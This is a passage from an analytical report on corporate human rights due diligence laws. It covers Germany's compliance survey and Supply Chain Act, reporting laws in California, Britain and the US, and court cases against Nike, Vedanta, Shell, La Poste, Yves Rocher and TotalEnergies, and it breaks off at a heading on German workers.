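A company counted as a "complier" only if it satisfied all five elements. Suppose Tarn, the invented shirt company, were German and had 800 employees. It has a human rights policy, a section on human rights in its annual report and a complaints hotline, but it has looked for risks only in its own warehouse. Tarn would fail the second element, and so count as a non-complier, because the action plan called for an analysis of the whole value chain. It would probably fail the third too, since its measures could not address risks it had never looked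 for.

Tarn could still pass if it had a good reason for the gap. Under the "comply or explain" rule, a company that did not meet a requirement could explain why in writing. Reviewers might excuse a service firm for ignoring its indirect suppliers if those suppliers hardly mattered to its business. They generally rejected the excuse that a company had no influence over its supply chain, because a company can find out about a danger even if it cannot remove it.

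The reviewers compared each company's answers with one another, with its public documents and with media reports. A second reviewer from a different firm in the consortium then checked the result. If a contradiction could change a company's overall rating and the company had agreed to be contacted, the reviewers asked about it. They did not inspect sites or audit companies' procedures, so the survey measured what companies could plausibly describe.

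Finally, the statisticians corrected for differences between the companies that replied and those that did not. Large companies had replied more often than small ones, so the statisticians gave the small ones more weight. Interest in the subject was harder to correct for. The consortium searched online for a public human rights statement from every company it had contacted. Two thirds of those that replied had one, compared with 48% of the whole sample, which implies about 43% of those that did not reply. The statisticians adjusted for this too, but other differences in motivation may have remained. They tried four defensible sets of weights and published each result as a range. They concluded that the true share of compliers was unlikely to be above the range and might be below it.

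### Which companies complied?

In 2020, between 13% and 17% of companies met the standard, or between 10% and 20% after allowing for sampling error. The ranges below come from the final report.

| Element | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | 40.6–47.5% | 38.0–45.3% |
| Risk analysis | 24.8–26.8% | 20.2–24.0% |
| Measures and checks | 29.7–33.3% | 20.8–25.1% |
| Reporting | 62.0–65.2% | 59.0–62.8% |
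| Grievance mechanism | 61.4–63.0% | 56.3–58.4% |
| **All five** | **16.7–18.6%** | **12.8–16.5%** |

The consortium attributed the overall fall in 2020 to better weighting data, and the larger fall in the third element to a change in the answer options. The lower figures therefore do not show that companies were getting worse, but nothing in the two surveys suggests that companies were on course to reach 50%.

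A simple calculation shows how compliance was distributed. Suppose that passing one element had no bearing on whether a company passed the others. The share passing all five would then be the product of the five rates. With the midpoints of the 2020 ranges, that is

0.417 × 0.221 × 0.230 × 0.609 × 0.574 ≈ 0.0074,

or 0.7%, about 55 companies in the whole country. The low ends of the ranges give 0.5% and the high ends 1.0%. The actual share was about twenty times the midpoint estimate, which works out at roughly 950 to 1,220 companies.

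The same companies tended to pass every element. About 22% passed the risk analysis and about 15% passed all five elements, so roughly two thirds of the companies with an adequate risk analysis also passed the other four. If the elements had been independent, only about 3% of those companies would have done so.

The scoring explains part of this clustering. The requirements under the last three elements depended partly on the risks a company had named under the second, and the measures in its action plan had to follow from its risk analysis. Counting the second and third elements as a single test raises the expected share to 3.2%, still less than a quarter of the actual share. The remaining gap is hard to interpret precisely, because reporting and grievance mechanisms also depended somewhat on the risk analysis. But it is consistent with a minority of companies running the whole process while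 most of the others had only parts of it.

Those parts were usually the visible ones. At least 59% of companies passed the review of their reporting, but at most 24% passed the review of their risk analysis. So at least 35% of all companies satisfied the reviewers on reporting without properly looking for the harm they were supposed to report on.

The consortium also pooled both samples to compare types of company, though it warned that these comparisons were not representative. The group that combined food, wood, textiles and leather was well above average. Engineering, electronics, construction and energy were well below it, as were manufacturers with 501 to 1,000 employees. Campaigns over clothing and food may explain the better results in those industries, but the survey did not test this. Members of industry schemes on human rights also did better than average, although fewer than half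 of them complied. Joining may have prompted companies to act, or companies that were already acting may have joined.

### Was the bar too high or too low?

Green (2020) reported in *In Germany, voluntary monitoring of supply chain abuses 'has failed'* that the Confederation of German Employers' Associations attacked the standard in July 2020 as overly onerous. The complaint has some force, since a company could do well on four of the five elements and still fail because of the fifth. The ministries had partly anticipated this by creating one category for companies "on the right track", which had missed at most three of the questions that counted, and another for companies with a credible plan to comply by the end of the year. Adding both groups to the compliant companies brings the total to at most 29%.

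The result did not depend on the all-or-nothing rule either, because fewer than a quarter of companies met the risk analysis requirement on its own. About half had some kind of risk analysis, so the government could have got near 50% only by accepting any analysis, however narrow.

NGOs and unions thought the standard was too lenient. Forum Menschenrechte's *Nationaler Aktionsplan Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte* (2020), a joint statement with the German trade union federation and others, pointed out that a policy could pass if it mentioned the core labour standards but no other human rights. On one question, a company could pass by considering only the risks to its own staff. A 2019 parliamentary question in the Bundestag asked why the government had accepted multiple-choice questions, which many human rights specialists considered uninformative. The consortium conceded that the action plan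 was less specific than the Guiding Principles in places, and that satisfying the plan did not necessarily mean meeting the Principles.

The ministries had also fought over the method. All ten on the responsible committee had to agree to every report, and their disagreements delayed the 2019 survey by about three months. The delay was probably worth it, because a ministry that disliked the result in 2020 could hardly reject a method it had approved in 2019.

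### From a percentage to a statute

The consortium gave the ministry a first indication of the results on 14 July 2020. The press reported a preliminary figure of 22%, which was higher than the final one but far below the target. That month the labour minister, Hubertus Heil, and the development minister, Gerd Müller, promised a draft law by the end of August. The economy minister, Peter Altmaier, warned against "a national patchwork" of laws within the EU. He was objecting to who would legislate, a weaker argument than claiming that companies were already doing enough. The discount retailer KiK and the food company Nestlé were among the businesses calling for legislation.

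*From voluntary to mandatory corporate accountability* (Weihrauch, Carodenuto and Leipold, 2023) argues that the survey was decisive, based on policy documents and 21 interviews with people involved in the debate. In this account, the monitoring gave a law legitimacy and created an opportunity for NGOs and sympathetic politicians, who used it to build a broad coalition that included some companies.

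The government's own explanation supports them. CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act*, an official guide, concludes directly from the survey result that voluntary commitments were not enough. But "decisive" may be too strong. The development ministry had drafted a bill that leaked in 2019, a year before the final result, so some ministers already wanted a law. France had legislated without any comparable survey. The survey probably took away the opponents' best argument when a law already had powerful supporters. The coalition agreement mattered as much as the survey result, because without it the 13% figure would have been embarrassing but would have had no agreed consequence.

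The survey also did not settle what the law should contain. The cabinet adopted the bill on 3 March 2021, parliament passed it in June, and it appeared in the official gazette on 22 July. From 2023 the law applied to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. These companies had to analyse risks, take preventive and remedial measures, set up a complaints procedure and report each year. The federal export control office (BAFA) could fine large companies up to 2% of their turnover, and a company that broke the law could lose access to public contracts.

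The act created no new civil liability. *Responsibility in Supply Chains* (2021), by Maihold, Müller and colleagues, describes the act as an otherwise good start that left this powerful tool unused. In *Germany call for an improvement of the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, blamed the act's weaknesses on pressure from business associations.

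The survey had also revealed problems that the act only partly addressed. Companies had failed mainly because they did not look beyond their own operations, yet the act required regular analysis only as far as their direct suppliers. The voluntary action plan had covered the whole supply chain. By the survey's figures, the act also excluded about half the companies whose failure had justified it, including the smaller manufacturers with some of the worst results. Of the 7,396 companies in the original population, 3,717 had between 501 and 1,000 employees, although the survey and the act count employees differently.

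### Laws that require only a report

Germany had to run a survey because companies had no general duty to report what they were doing. Other governments had imposed such a duty, hoping that investors, customers and campaigners would use the reports to put pressure on companies.

California passed one of the earliest of these laws in 2010. Its Transparency in Supply Chains Act requires retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide sales above $100 million to disclose what, if anything, they do about slavery and human trafficking in their supply chains. The state attorney general can ask a court to order a company to publish this disclosure but cannot fine it under the act. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has the same basic design.

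In 2010, the US Congress addressed a more specific subject in Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Sales of these metals had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies listed in the United States that need the metals for their products must investigate where the metals come from and file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company that could not rule out that a product's metals had financed these groups also had to describe the product, in the filing and on its website, as not having been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

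The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government may often require sellers to state plain facts about their goods, but the majority thought this phrase conveyed a moral judgement and forced a company to "confess blood on its hands" even if it might reject any responsibility for the war. The SEC could instead have compiled and published its own list of products. The court reconsidered the case in 2015 and reached the same result, again by two votes to one.

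The rest of the rule remained in force, so companies still had to investigate and file reports. The ruling therefore left room for U.S. disclosure laws, but their wording matters because a legislature can more safely require a company to report where a metal came from than to call its own product tainted.

Compliance with these laws was patchy. In 2019 Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, who reviewed the Modern Slavery Act for the British government, estimated that around 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all. American companies did file conflict minerals reports, but the reports often contained little information. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that 67% of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine which country their minerals came from.

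Other disclosure laws have had similar results. *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure* cites a review of American laws by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who concluded that mandated disclosure "rarely succeeds". Vague requirements let companies leave out what they would rather not publish, readers struggle to compare the disclosures, and regulators often lack the power or staff to follow up.

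### How weak reports became evidence

Campaigners could count even poor reports. When a law defines which companies must publish, people can also count those that have not. Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss could not have made their estimate without such a law.

Benchmarks did something similar for companies that no such law covered. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, founded by a group of investors and NGOs, scores large companies on what they publish about human rights. In 2019 it assessed 200 companies. Their average score was 24%, and nearly half scored zero on every indicator of due diligence. A company that does good work but publishes little about it will score badly, and skilled reporting may earn a company a higher score than its work deserves. But most of these companies had endorsed human rights in general terms, and the scores made it hard to claim that they had acted on those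 endorsements.

*Beyond Compliance* (2025), by the anti-slavery organisation Walk Free, makes the most direct comparison between reporting laws and due diligence laws. Walk Free and the data platform Wikirate examined 126 statements under the British and Australian modern slavery acts and 99 under the French, German and Norwegian due diligence laws. Under the due diligence laws, 78% of companies reported a complaints channel that supply-chain workers could use, compared with 41% under the modern slavery acts. Statements under the narrower modern slavery acts were more likely to identify an incident as modern slavery or forced labour, at 16% compared with 12% under the due diligence laws.

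Walk Free concluded that governments should adopt due diligence laws that require explicit reporting on forced labour. The group campaigns on the issue, its samples were small, and the companies reported under different rules and in different periods, but the gap in complaints channels is still large enough to take seriously. Workers may not know about a published channel, though, and Walk Free found that very few companies disclosed how many people had used theirs.

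### Did reporting laws use up the will for stronger ones?

Reporting laws may also have delayed stronger legislation. A government that has just passed a reporting law can say it has dealt with the problem, and campaigners who spent years on that law may have little energy left for another bill. Ten years after the Modern Slavery Act, Britain still had no general due diligence law, and neither California nor the US federal government had one either.

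France and the EU both required companies to report on social and environmental matters years before requiring due diligence, so lawmakers had time to see how little reporting alone achieved.

The order of events therefore proves little. It seems to matter more whether politicians offered reporting as a substitute while a stronger bill was under discussion. The French Senate's attempt to do this failed, but in Switzerland a law that mostly required reporting replaced a stricter proposal that most voters had supported. The Swiss case is the best evidence that reporting can displace a duty of care.

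Britain is a less certain case. NGOs' praise for the Modern Slavery Act fits the theory. But if Evans is right that campaigners outside France already doubted they could win anything stronger, there was little political will for the act to use up.

### What France, Germany and Norway made companies disclose

Due diligence laws need reports too, because outsiders cannot judge work they never see. Two of the three early European laws let companies choose the format. France requires a vigilance plan, and Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, requires an account of the company's due diligence. In Germany, BAFA wrote a questionnaire with between 69 and 166 questions, depending on the company's answers. They included where harm had occurred, what the company had done about it and how many complaints it had received.

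*Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure* compares reports from thirty large companies in each country. The table combines its results with Walk Free's, which come from 31 French, 31 German and 37 Norwegian statements.

| | France | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Company's own | Fixed questions | Company's own |
| Companies reporting actual harm, out of 30 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
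| Statements disclosing worker exploitation | 26% | 58% | 24% |
| Statements identifying modern slavery risks | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Statements reporting a complaints channel for supply-chain workers | 81% | 97% | 59% |

The two studies define harm differently, which partly explains why their figures for France and Norway differ so much. Both found that German companies disclosed much more harm. The most likely reason is that these companies were asked about it directly. The Norwegian act also requires companies to report actual harm, but its wording is general, and only two of the thirty companies reported any. Norwegian companies did best at naming modern slavery risks, which Walk Free attributes to the act's more detailed requirements on identifying risks.

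Selection may explain part of the German lead. BAFA kept extending the deadline, so the thirty German companies in the comparison had all published their reports before they had to. Companies with nothing to hide, or with better systems for finding abuse, may have been more willing to publish early. The German companies were also much larger than most of the Norwegian ones. But size does not explain the contrast with France, where the companies were also very large and only L'Oréal reported any concrete violations.

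Length did not make the reports better. The longest French plan had 38,640 words, most of them about procedures. Companies in all three countries preferred to write about "risks", a word that can cover almost anything. Several listed a risk to freedom of association in China, where independent trade unions do not exist, so the violation is certain. Others called modern slavery a risk of their industry and moved on to staff training without finding out whether it was happening in their own supply chains.

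A fixed questionnaire did not prevent evasion either. The shipping company Hapag-Lloyd reported a risk of excessive working hours at its companies worldwide, but when asked where, it selected Germany, where it has its headquarters. Half the companies in the German sample reported no actual harm anywhere, which is hard to believe of large multinationals. But a regulator can at least challenge specific answers. For example, the travel group TUI reported child labour at a hotel in Turkey, so a regulator can ask its competitors there why they found none.

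The complaint figures show why someone has to follow up on what companies report. The German companies reported 3,045 complaints, investigated 2,076 and decided 91 in favour of the person complaining, about 3% of the total. The procedures may have failed people with valid complaints, or many of the complaints may have had nothing to do with human rights, since many companies used general whistleblowing hotlines. The reports do not show how many of the rejected complaints were justified. In 2025 the German government proposed abolishing the annual reports.

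Norway's law lets anyone write to a company and ask how it deals with actual or potential harm. The Consumer Authority can penalise a company that does not reply.

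## What did lawsuits contribute?

Public authorities follow up on companies' reports in Germany and Norway, while France relies on people to sue. Campaigners were suing companies over their public statements long before the French act, using general advertising and negligence laws. These cases gave voluntary statements some legal weight even where no statute required due diligence.

### Nike's answers to its critics

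In the 1990s, campaigners and journalists accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories where people worked in dangerous conditions for very low pay. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, whose sports departments were important customers. It said workers earned at least the legal minimum wage and that the factories obeyed local safety rules.

Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998, arguing that its statements were untrue and therefore broke California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition. At the time, those laws allowed any member of the public to sue. Nike replied that it was taking part in a political debate. The First Amendment strongly protects political argument, even when the speaker gets facts wrong, but does not protect false advertising.

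Two lower courts agreed with Nike. In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed them 4–3. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was a business, its audience included likely customers, and it was describing facts about its own operations. The court did not decide whether the statements were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding it. That September Nike settled by promising $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

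Consumer groups still use this approach. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that several environmental claims on Volvic water bottles were misleading, according to 24matins' *Volvic condamné pour ses promesses vertes, Danone annonce faire appel* (2026). The court ordered the brand to pay a consumer association €75,000 and display the judgment on its home page for six months. Danone, which owns Volvic, said it would appeal.

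However, advertising law protects buyers, so a worker in a supplier's factory benefits only indirectly. A company can also avoid the risk by saying nothing.

### Group policies as evidence of control

English law, like French law, treats a parent company as separate from its subsidiaries, but the parent can owe a duty of care to a subsidiary's neighbours if it has been involved enough in the subsidiary's operations. Two groups of claimants used parent companies' policies as evidence of that involvement.

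In Vedanta v. Lungowe, 1,826 Zambian villagers said that waste from the Nchanga copper mine had polluted the water they drank and used on their fields. A Zambian subsidiary of the British company Vedanta ran the mine. Vedanta argued that the claim against it was too weak to go ahead in England. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in April 2019, partly because of Vedanta's own publications. In one report, Vedanta had discussed the problems at Nchanga and stated that its board oversaw all its subsidiaries.

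Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, held that a parent may owe a duty if it sets standards for the whole group and takes active steps to make subsidiaries follow them. It may owe the same duty if it has told the public that it takes such steps, even if it does not.

Suppose Tarn, the invented shirt company, were British and owned a dye works abroad. If its website said only that Tarn expects its subsidiaries to obey the law, residents near the dye works would have little evidence against Tarn. If the website said that Tarn's engineers inspect every site and enforce a group standard on waste water, the residents could argue that Tarn had taken responsibility for the water. They would still have to prove that Tarn was careless and that this made them ill.

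Okpabi v. Shell concerned oil spills around Ogale and Bille, two communities in the Niger Delta. In 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim against the parent company by two votes to one. The majority thought that a parent does not control a subsidiary merely by applying the same policies to all its subsidiaries. In February 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. It rejected any general rule that group policies cannot create a duty of care, and criticised the lower courts for trying to settle disputed facts before Shell had disclosed its internal documents.

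Neither ruling found a parent company liable. The Supreme Court decided only that the claims were arguable enough to proceed. Vedanta and its subsidiary settled with 2,571 claimants in January 2021 without admitting liability. In the Shell case, the High Court was still deciding preliminary questions of Nigerian law in 2025. Even a claimant who establishes a duty has much left to prove. Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reports that Shell, sued by Nigerian communities over spills, argues that criminal gangs caused most of the damage by stealing oil, and that alleged systemic failings at Shell cannot make it liable for the gangs' acts.

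### Shell and the unwritten standard of care

In Milieudefensie v. Shell, Dutch judges used the UN Guiding Principles directly. Dutch tort law requires people and companies to meet an unwritten standard of proper conduct. The environmental group Milieudefensie and other claimants asked the district court in The Hague to decide what this standard required of an oil company given climate change.

The court used the Guiding Principles, among other sources, to interpret the standard. Shell had said it supported them, but the court considered this irrelevant. In its view, the Principles were so widely endorsed that they could guide its judgment of any company, even one that had never committed to them. In May 2021 it ordered Shell to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but for these Shell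 only had to make a serious effort.

In November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reports that the judges could not determine a precise percentage. Climate science provides emissions pathways for the world and for whole industries, but the court found no agreed way to derive one company's share from them. It also doubted that ordering Shell to sell less fuel would help, since customers could buy from other suppliers.

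Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target binds Shell to very little. Shell considers a binding target ineffective and counter-productive, according to Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). The court heard both sides on 22 May 2026 and will review only how the appeal judges applied the law and explained their decision. Insurance Journal expected a ruling in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected it in the second or third quarter.

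Under the current ruling, Shell therefore has a duty but no court-ordered figure for meeting it. German judges have been less willing to recognise such a duty. In May 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruling on climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, did not accept that civil courts had a role in making companies cut emissions, as Chambers notes.

### Four years of procedure in France

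France had a statute written for such claims, but gaps in it delayed claimants. The act referred cases to "the competent court" without naming one. Parties argued over whether civil or commercial courts should hear the cases until December 2021, when parliament assigned them all to the civil court in Paris (Gérard-Rodriguez, *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*, 2025).

NGOs filed the first suit in October 2019, over TotalEnergies' oil project in Uganda and Tanzania. In February 2023 the Paris court rejected it without ruling on the company's vigilance plan. It held that the claims differed too much from the NGOs' formal notice and needed a full trial instead of the urgent procedure the NGOs had chosen. Unusually, the court had invited three law professors to give their views. It also criticised the act for setting "monumental goals" without clear standards.

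Other cases failed that summer. NGOs had sued over contaminated drinking water in Osorno, Chile, but had named the wrong company in the Suez group. In July the court also rejected a climate case against TotalEnergies.

The Paris Court of Appeal was more lenient in its rulings of 18 June 2024. It held that a lawsuit need not repeat the formal notice exactly if it concerns substantially the same obligations and risks. It also held that claimants may challenge a newer plan than the one they first complained about. The rulings revived the climate case and a case about a wind farm that the electricity company EDF had planned in Mexico, but not the Suez case.

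Some companies changed their plans without a judgment. Kenyan organisations and the NGO Data Rights sued Idemia in July 2022 over technology for collecting Kenyans' biometric data. A year later the two sides agreed on amendments to Idemia's plan, according to *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026), a list of cases by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Still, Gérard-Rodriguez counts only 30 public formal notices and 13 lawsuits between 2017 and 2024, when about 280 companies were subject to the act.

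### La Poste: what makes a plan good enough?

The first ruling on a plan's quality came on 5 December 2023. The trade union Sud PTT had sued the French postal company, La Poste, over undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The Paris court ordered La Poste to revise its plan, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order on 17 June 2025. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance* describes four faults that the appeal judges confirmed:

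- The risk map was too general and did not pick out the most serious risks.
- La Poste's checks on suppliers did not follow from the risks on the map.
- La Poste could not show that it had discussed the alert system with unions before designing it.
- Its many performance indicators had no clear connection to the risks or to the measures against them.

Many French companies pair a vague risk map with long descriptions of their procedures, which is not enough under this test. But the judges refused the union's request for specific measures against illegal work and imposed no financial penalty.

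Claimants have to be precise too. In February 2025 the Paris court dismissed a case against the railway company SNCF because the unions had not shown clearly enough which risks were missing from its plan.

### Yves Rocher: the first damages

In January 2018 the Turkish union Petrol-İş started recruiting at a factory near Istanbul that belonged to the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher. Within a few months, 157 of the 379 workers had joined. The subsidiary challenged the union's status and began dismissing staff that May, 132 of them in the first wave. The parent company commissioned an audit, changed the local management and in March 2019 reached a settlement covering 126 workers. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, follows the case from there to the Paris court's ruling of 12 March 2026.

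Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied because the harm had happened in Turkey. That is the normal rule in the EU, but a court may apply its own country's law where that law protects a fundamental national interest. The judges found that the French parliament had intended the act to override foreign law in this way. Otherwise companies could have escaped the act whenever the harm occurred abroad, which is the problem it was meant to address.

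The judges then looked for fault in the vigilance plans. The 2017 and 2018 plans covered risks at suppliers but not at the group's own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher said it had prioritized the businesses it controlled least. The court accepted that a company may rank its risks, but not that it may leave out a whole category before assessing it.

Causation was harder to establish because local managers had dismissed the workers, while the parent had only written an inadequate plan. The court relied on a 2012 audit that had warned the parent, before it bought the factory, that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. The parent's response in 2018 also showed that it could intervene. The court concluded that Yves Rocher could have prevented the dismissals if it had included the risk in its plan.

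The damages were small, totaling €88,002, and came about eight years after the first dismissals. Of the 81 former employees who sued, 72 had already settled and could not claim again. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each. The union received €40,000, and the NGOs Sherpa and ActionAid France received a symbolic €1 each.

Bright and colleagues report two criticisms of the court's reasoning on causation. The first is that the court came close to presuming that any harm missing from a risk map was avoidable. Such a presumption would give claimants some of the help they lost in 2015, when French deputies dropped the reversed burden of proof, although claimants must still prove that the plan was inadequate. The second is that the court used the company's efforts to repair the harm as evidence against it, which might discourage other companies from making such efforts. American courts generally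 exclude later repairs as proof of negligence for this reason, but they may admit them to show that a defendant had control if the defendant disputes it.

The judgment took effect immediately but was not final. In late March 2026 Yves Rocher was still deciding whether to appeal, according to Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026).

### TotalEnergies: a company's own figures

The revived climate case, which concerned three categories of greenhouse gas emissions, reached judgment on 25 June 2026. TotalEnergies' vigilance plan covered emissions from its own operations (Scope 1) and from the electricity it buys (Scope 2), which together came to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The company covered other indirect emissions (Scope 3), including those from customers using its products, only in its separate sustainability report. Scope 3 emissions came to an estimated 342 million tonnes.

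TotalEnergies argued that climate change was a global problem outside the act's scope, and that the company did not control what its customers did. The act does not define "environment", so the judges consulted the parliamentary debates, then the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines on which deputies had based the bill, and concluded that the word included the climate. They also found that customers' emissions resulted from the company's activities, because oil that a company extracts and sells will almost inevitably be burned.

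The company's own statements supported this conclusion. In its *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), the Paris Court of Justice noted that TotalEnergies had published Scope 3 figures since 2016, so it could clearly calculate them. The company had also acknowledged that it could influence these emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sold. It had listed climate risks in its vigilance plans since March 2019, after NGOs and local authorities complained, though it maintained that the law did not require this.

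These statements mainly undermined TotalEnergies' argument that Scope 3 emissions were beyond its reach. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) likewise concludes that the court used the disclosures to show that managing these emissions was feasible. The statements were not decisive by themselves, since the link between extracting oil and burning it would exist even if the company had published nothing.

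The court gave TotalEnergies six months from formal delivery of the judgment to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them. It refused to set a reduction target or order an end to new oil and gas projects, because the act leaves the choice of measures to the company. It also declined to impose the daily penalty the claimants had requested.

TotalEnergies (2026) announced an appeal on 27 July. It pointed out that the public prosecutor had also considered climate change outside the act's scope, and argued that holding energy, car or aircraft companies responsible for their customers' conduct would undermine legal certainty. The order remains enforceable during the appeal. The case returns to the Paris court on 21 January 2027.

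### How judges made a short statute more precise

French judges have given companies much of the detail that parliament left out.

| What the act requires | What judges have added | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A map that identifies, analyses and ranks risks | It must single out the most serious risks | La Poste |
| | It must cover subsidiaries as well as suppliers | Yves Rocher |
| | An oil company must include emissions from its customers' use of fuel | TotalEnergies (under appeal) |
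| Regular assessments of suppliers | They must follow from the risk map | La Poste |
| An alert system set up in consultation with unions | The company must prove that it consulted them before designing it | La Poste |
| A way of monitoring measures | It must explain what effect the measures have had | La Poste |
| Compensation for harm a proper plan would have avoided | Victims abroad can claim it under French law | Yves Rocher |

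Much of this precision came from soft law, because judges have used the Guiding Principles to interpret the act. They have also used the EU's due diligence directive, although France had not yet written it into national law. A court may therefore use the Principles to judge the plan of a company that ignored them because they were voluntary.

However, judges can decide only the disputes that people bring, and most of these rulings come from a court of first instance. Judges have also said repeatedly that they can reject a plan as inadequate but cannot write a better one. A company can learn from the La Poste ruling how to organise a risk map, but not how many factories to inspect or how quickly to leave a bad supplier.

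### Does the threat of lawsuits make companies want clearer rules?

A company cannot easily budget for compliance if it does not know what a court will consider adequate. It may prefer a detailed rule, even a fairly demanding one, to waiting years for judges to decide. The French government could have clarified the act by decree, but had not done so by mid-2025. When La Poste appealed, it complained about the lack of official guidance. TotalEnergies made a similar argument about legal certainty.

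Both companies were defending themselves in court, so their complaints are weak evidence that they wanted more regulation. TotalEnergies would also have had a clear rule if the court had excluded climate change from the act. Lawsuits can lead companies to ask for a more precise law, but they can equally lead them to ask for a narrower one or for less liability, as the later fight over the EU directive showed.

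French companies' support for a European law does not show what lawsuits contributed either. Potier observed that support by 2019, four years before any court had ruled on the quality of a plan. The companies could have supported the law because they wanted equal treatment with foreign rivals, even if they did not fear lawsuits.

The uncertainty remains. On 3 December 2026, Boursorama's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reported that three associations had given the French group Roullier formal notice over environmental and health risks around Gabès, Tunisia.

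### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If courts can use a company's promises against it, the company has a reason to make fewer of them. Nike is the clearest example. Campaigners had pressed it to be more open, but when it settled with Kasky in 2003, it said it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and would keep limiting its public appearances in California.

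Nike resumed reporting in 2005, so its case shows only that liability can delay disclosure. That year it published a new report and a list of more than 700 supplier factories, which was more than most of its competitors disclosed. By then the lawsuit was over, and pressure from campaigners and investors may have mattered more than the remaining legal risk.

Shell's record is harder to interpret. In March 2024, while its appeal was pending, it weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its products and dropped its 2035 target. This is what we would expect if the objection were right. But BP, which was under no such court order, had weakened its own climate targets a year earlier, so changes in the oil market may explain both decisions.

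After Vedanta, a parent company might similarly be tempted to delete published statements about how closely its board supervises subsidiaries, or to supervise them less, which would be worse for people living near a subsidiary's mine. Deleting the statements alone offers limited protection, because claimants can also rely on the parent's conduct and, as in Okpabi, its internal documents. But claimants may not see those documents until the case is well under way, so published promises are especially useful to them at the start.

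TotalEnergies' experience may also make other companies cautious. The company added climate risks to its plan while denying that the law required this, and the court later cited the addition in support of a legal duty. Debevoise advises companies to make their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and public climate commitments consistent. A company can do this by improving its plan or by cutting back its commitments.

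A statutory duty reduces this temptation because companies can also be held liable for what they leave out. Nike could lawfully stop talking about its factories, but Yves Rocher lost in court because its plan left out its subsidiaries, and TotalEnergies lost because its plan left out Scope 3 emissions. Liability for promises is most likely to discourage companies from making them where the law doesn't require any. A company that must publish a plan but can choose its contents, as under California's SB 53, can still promise very little.

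The French act also leaves some of that freedom. TotalEnergies must now add measures on Scope 3, but it may choose modest ones. The Paris court has said that measures must be reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks, and it has reserved the right to review what the company produces. Unless the appeal court overturns the judgment first, that review will test how much the act requires a company to promise.

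## What happened after the laws were passed?

Parliaments passed these laws to reduce abuses such as factories not paying their workers and mines poisoning rivers. Researchers have mostly studied what companies write and which procedures they run. They have found real changes inside companies, and campaigners have documented gains for particular groups of workers, but researchers have not established whether abuse has become less common. Meanwhile, the EU has narrowed its directive, and Germany has largely stopped enforcing its act.

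### What changed inside French companies

Schilling-Vacaflor and Gustafsson (2023), in *Towards more sustainable global supply chains*, started with ten French food and farming companies from Forest 500, a database of companies whose products are linked to deforestation. Four of them, Carrefour, Casino, Danone and Savencia, had published vigilance plans. The researchers compared the 20 plans these four companies produced between 2017 and 2021 and did 22 interviews with company staff, auditors, consultants, NGOs and others.

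All four companies improved their procedures. Their first plans were short and explained little, but later ones described more thorough risk assessments and more preventive measures. Casino and Savencia set up committees to apply the act. Casino and Danone opened their complaints systems to people outside the company.

The companies could not tell whether any of this helped. They counted the suppliers that had joined a scheme or attended training but did not find out what had changed for workers. Savencia acknowledged in 2020 that its map showed "theoretical" risks and that it still had to work out which existed in its own supply chains. Danone examined its soy supply chain for deforestation but did not report on human rights there. None of the four companies reported consulting the communities that its business might harm. One manager admitted that over 90% of the people using the company's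 complaints system were its own employees.

In 2021, the four companies with plans averaged 36 out of 100 on sustainability in Forest 500, compared with about 11 for the six without plans, though Savencia, one of the four, scored only 7. These scores come from a single year, so the four may already have been ahead before the act.

By the NGOs' count, 44 of the 263 companies covered by the act had still not published any plan in 2021, although that share had been falling. A few disputed that the act applied to them.

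Lawsuits changed companies in different ways. Of two companies that faced claims under the act, one created new units for human rights and due diligence, while the other moved responsibility from its human rights staff to its lawyers. Casino, which NGOs sued in March 2021 over beef from Brazil and Colombia, devoted five pages of that year's plan to Brazilian beef. The plan listed schemes and webinars for controlling direct suppliers, but Casino could not trace the ranches that sold them cattle. Schilling-Vacaflor and Gustafsson call this kind of response a "due diligence defence", because the company proves that it followed a procedure without showing that the risk has fallen.

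### Workers who used the German act

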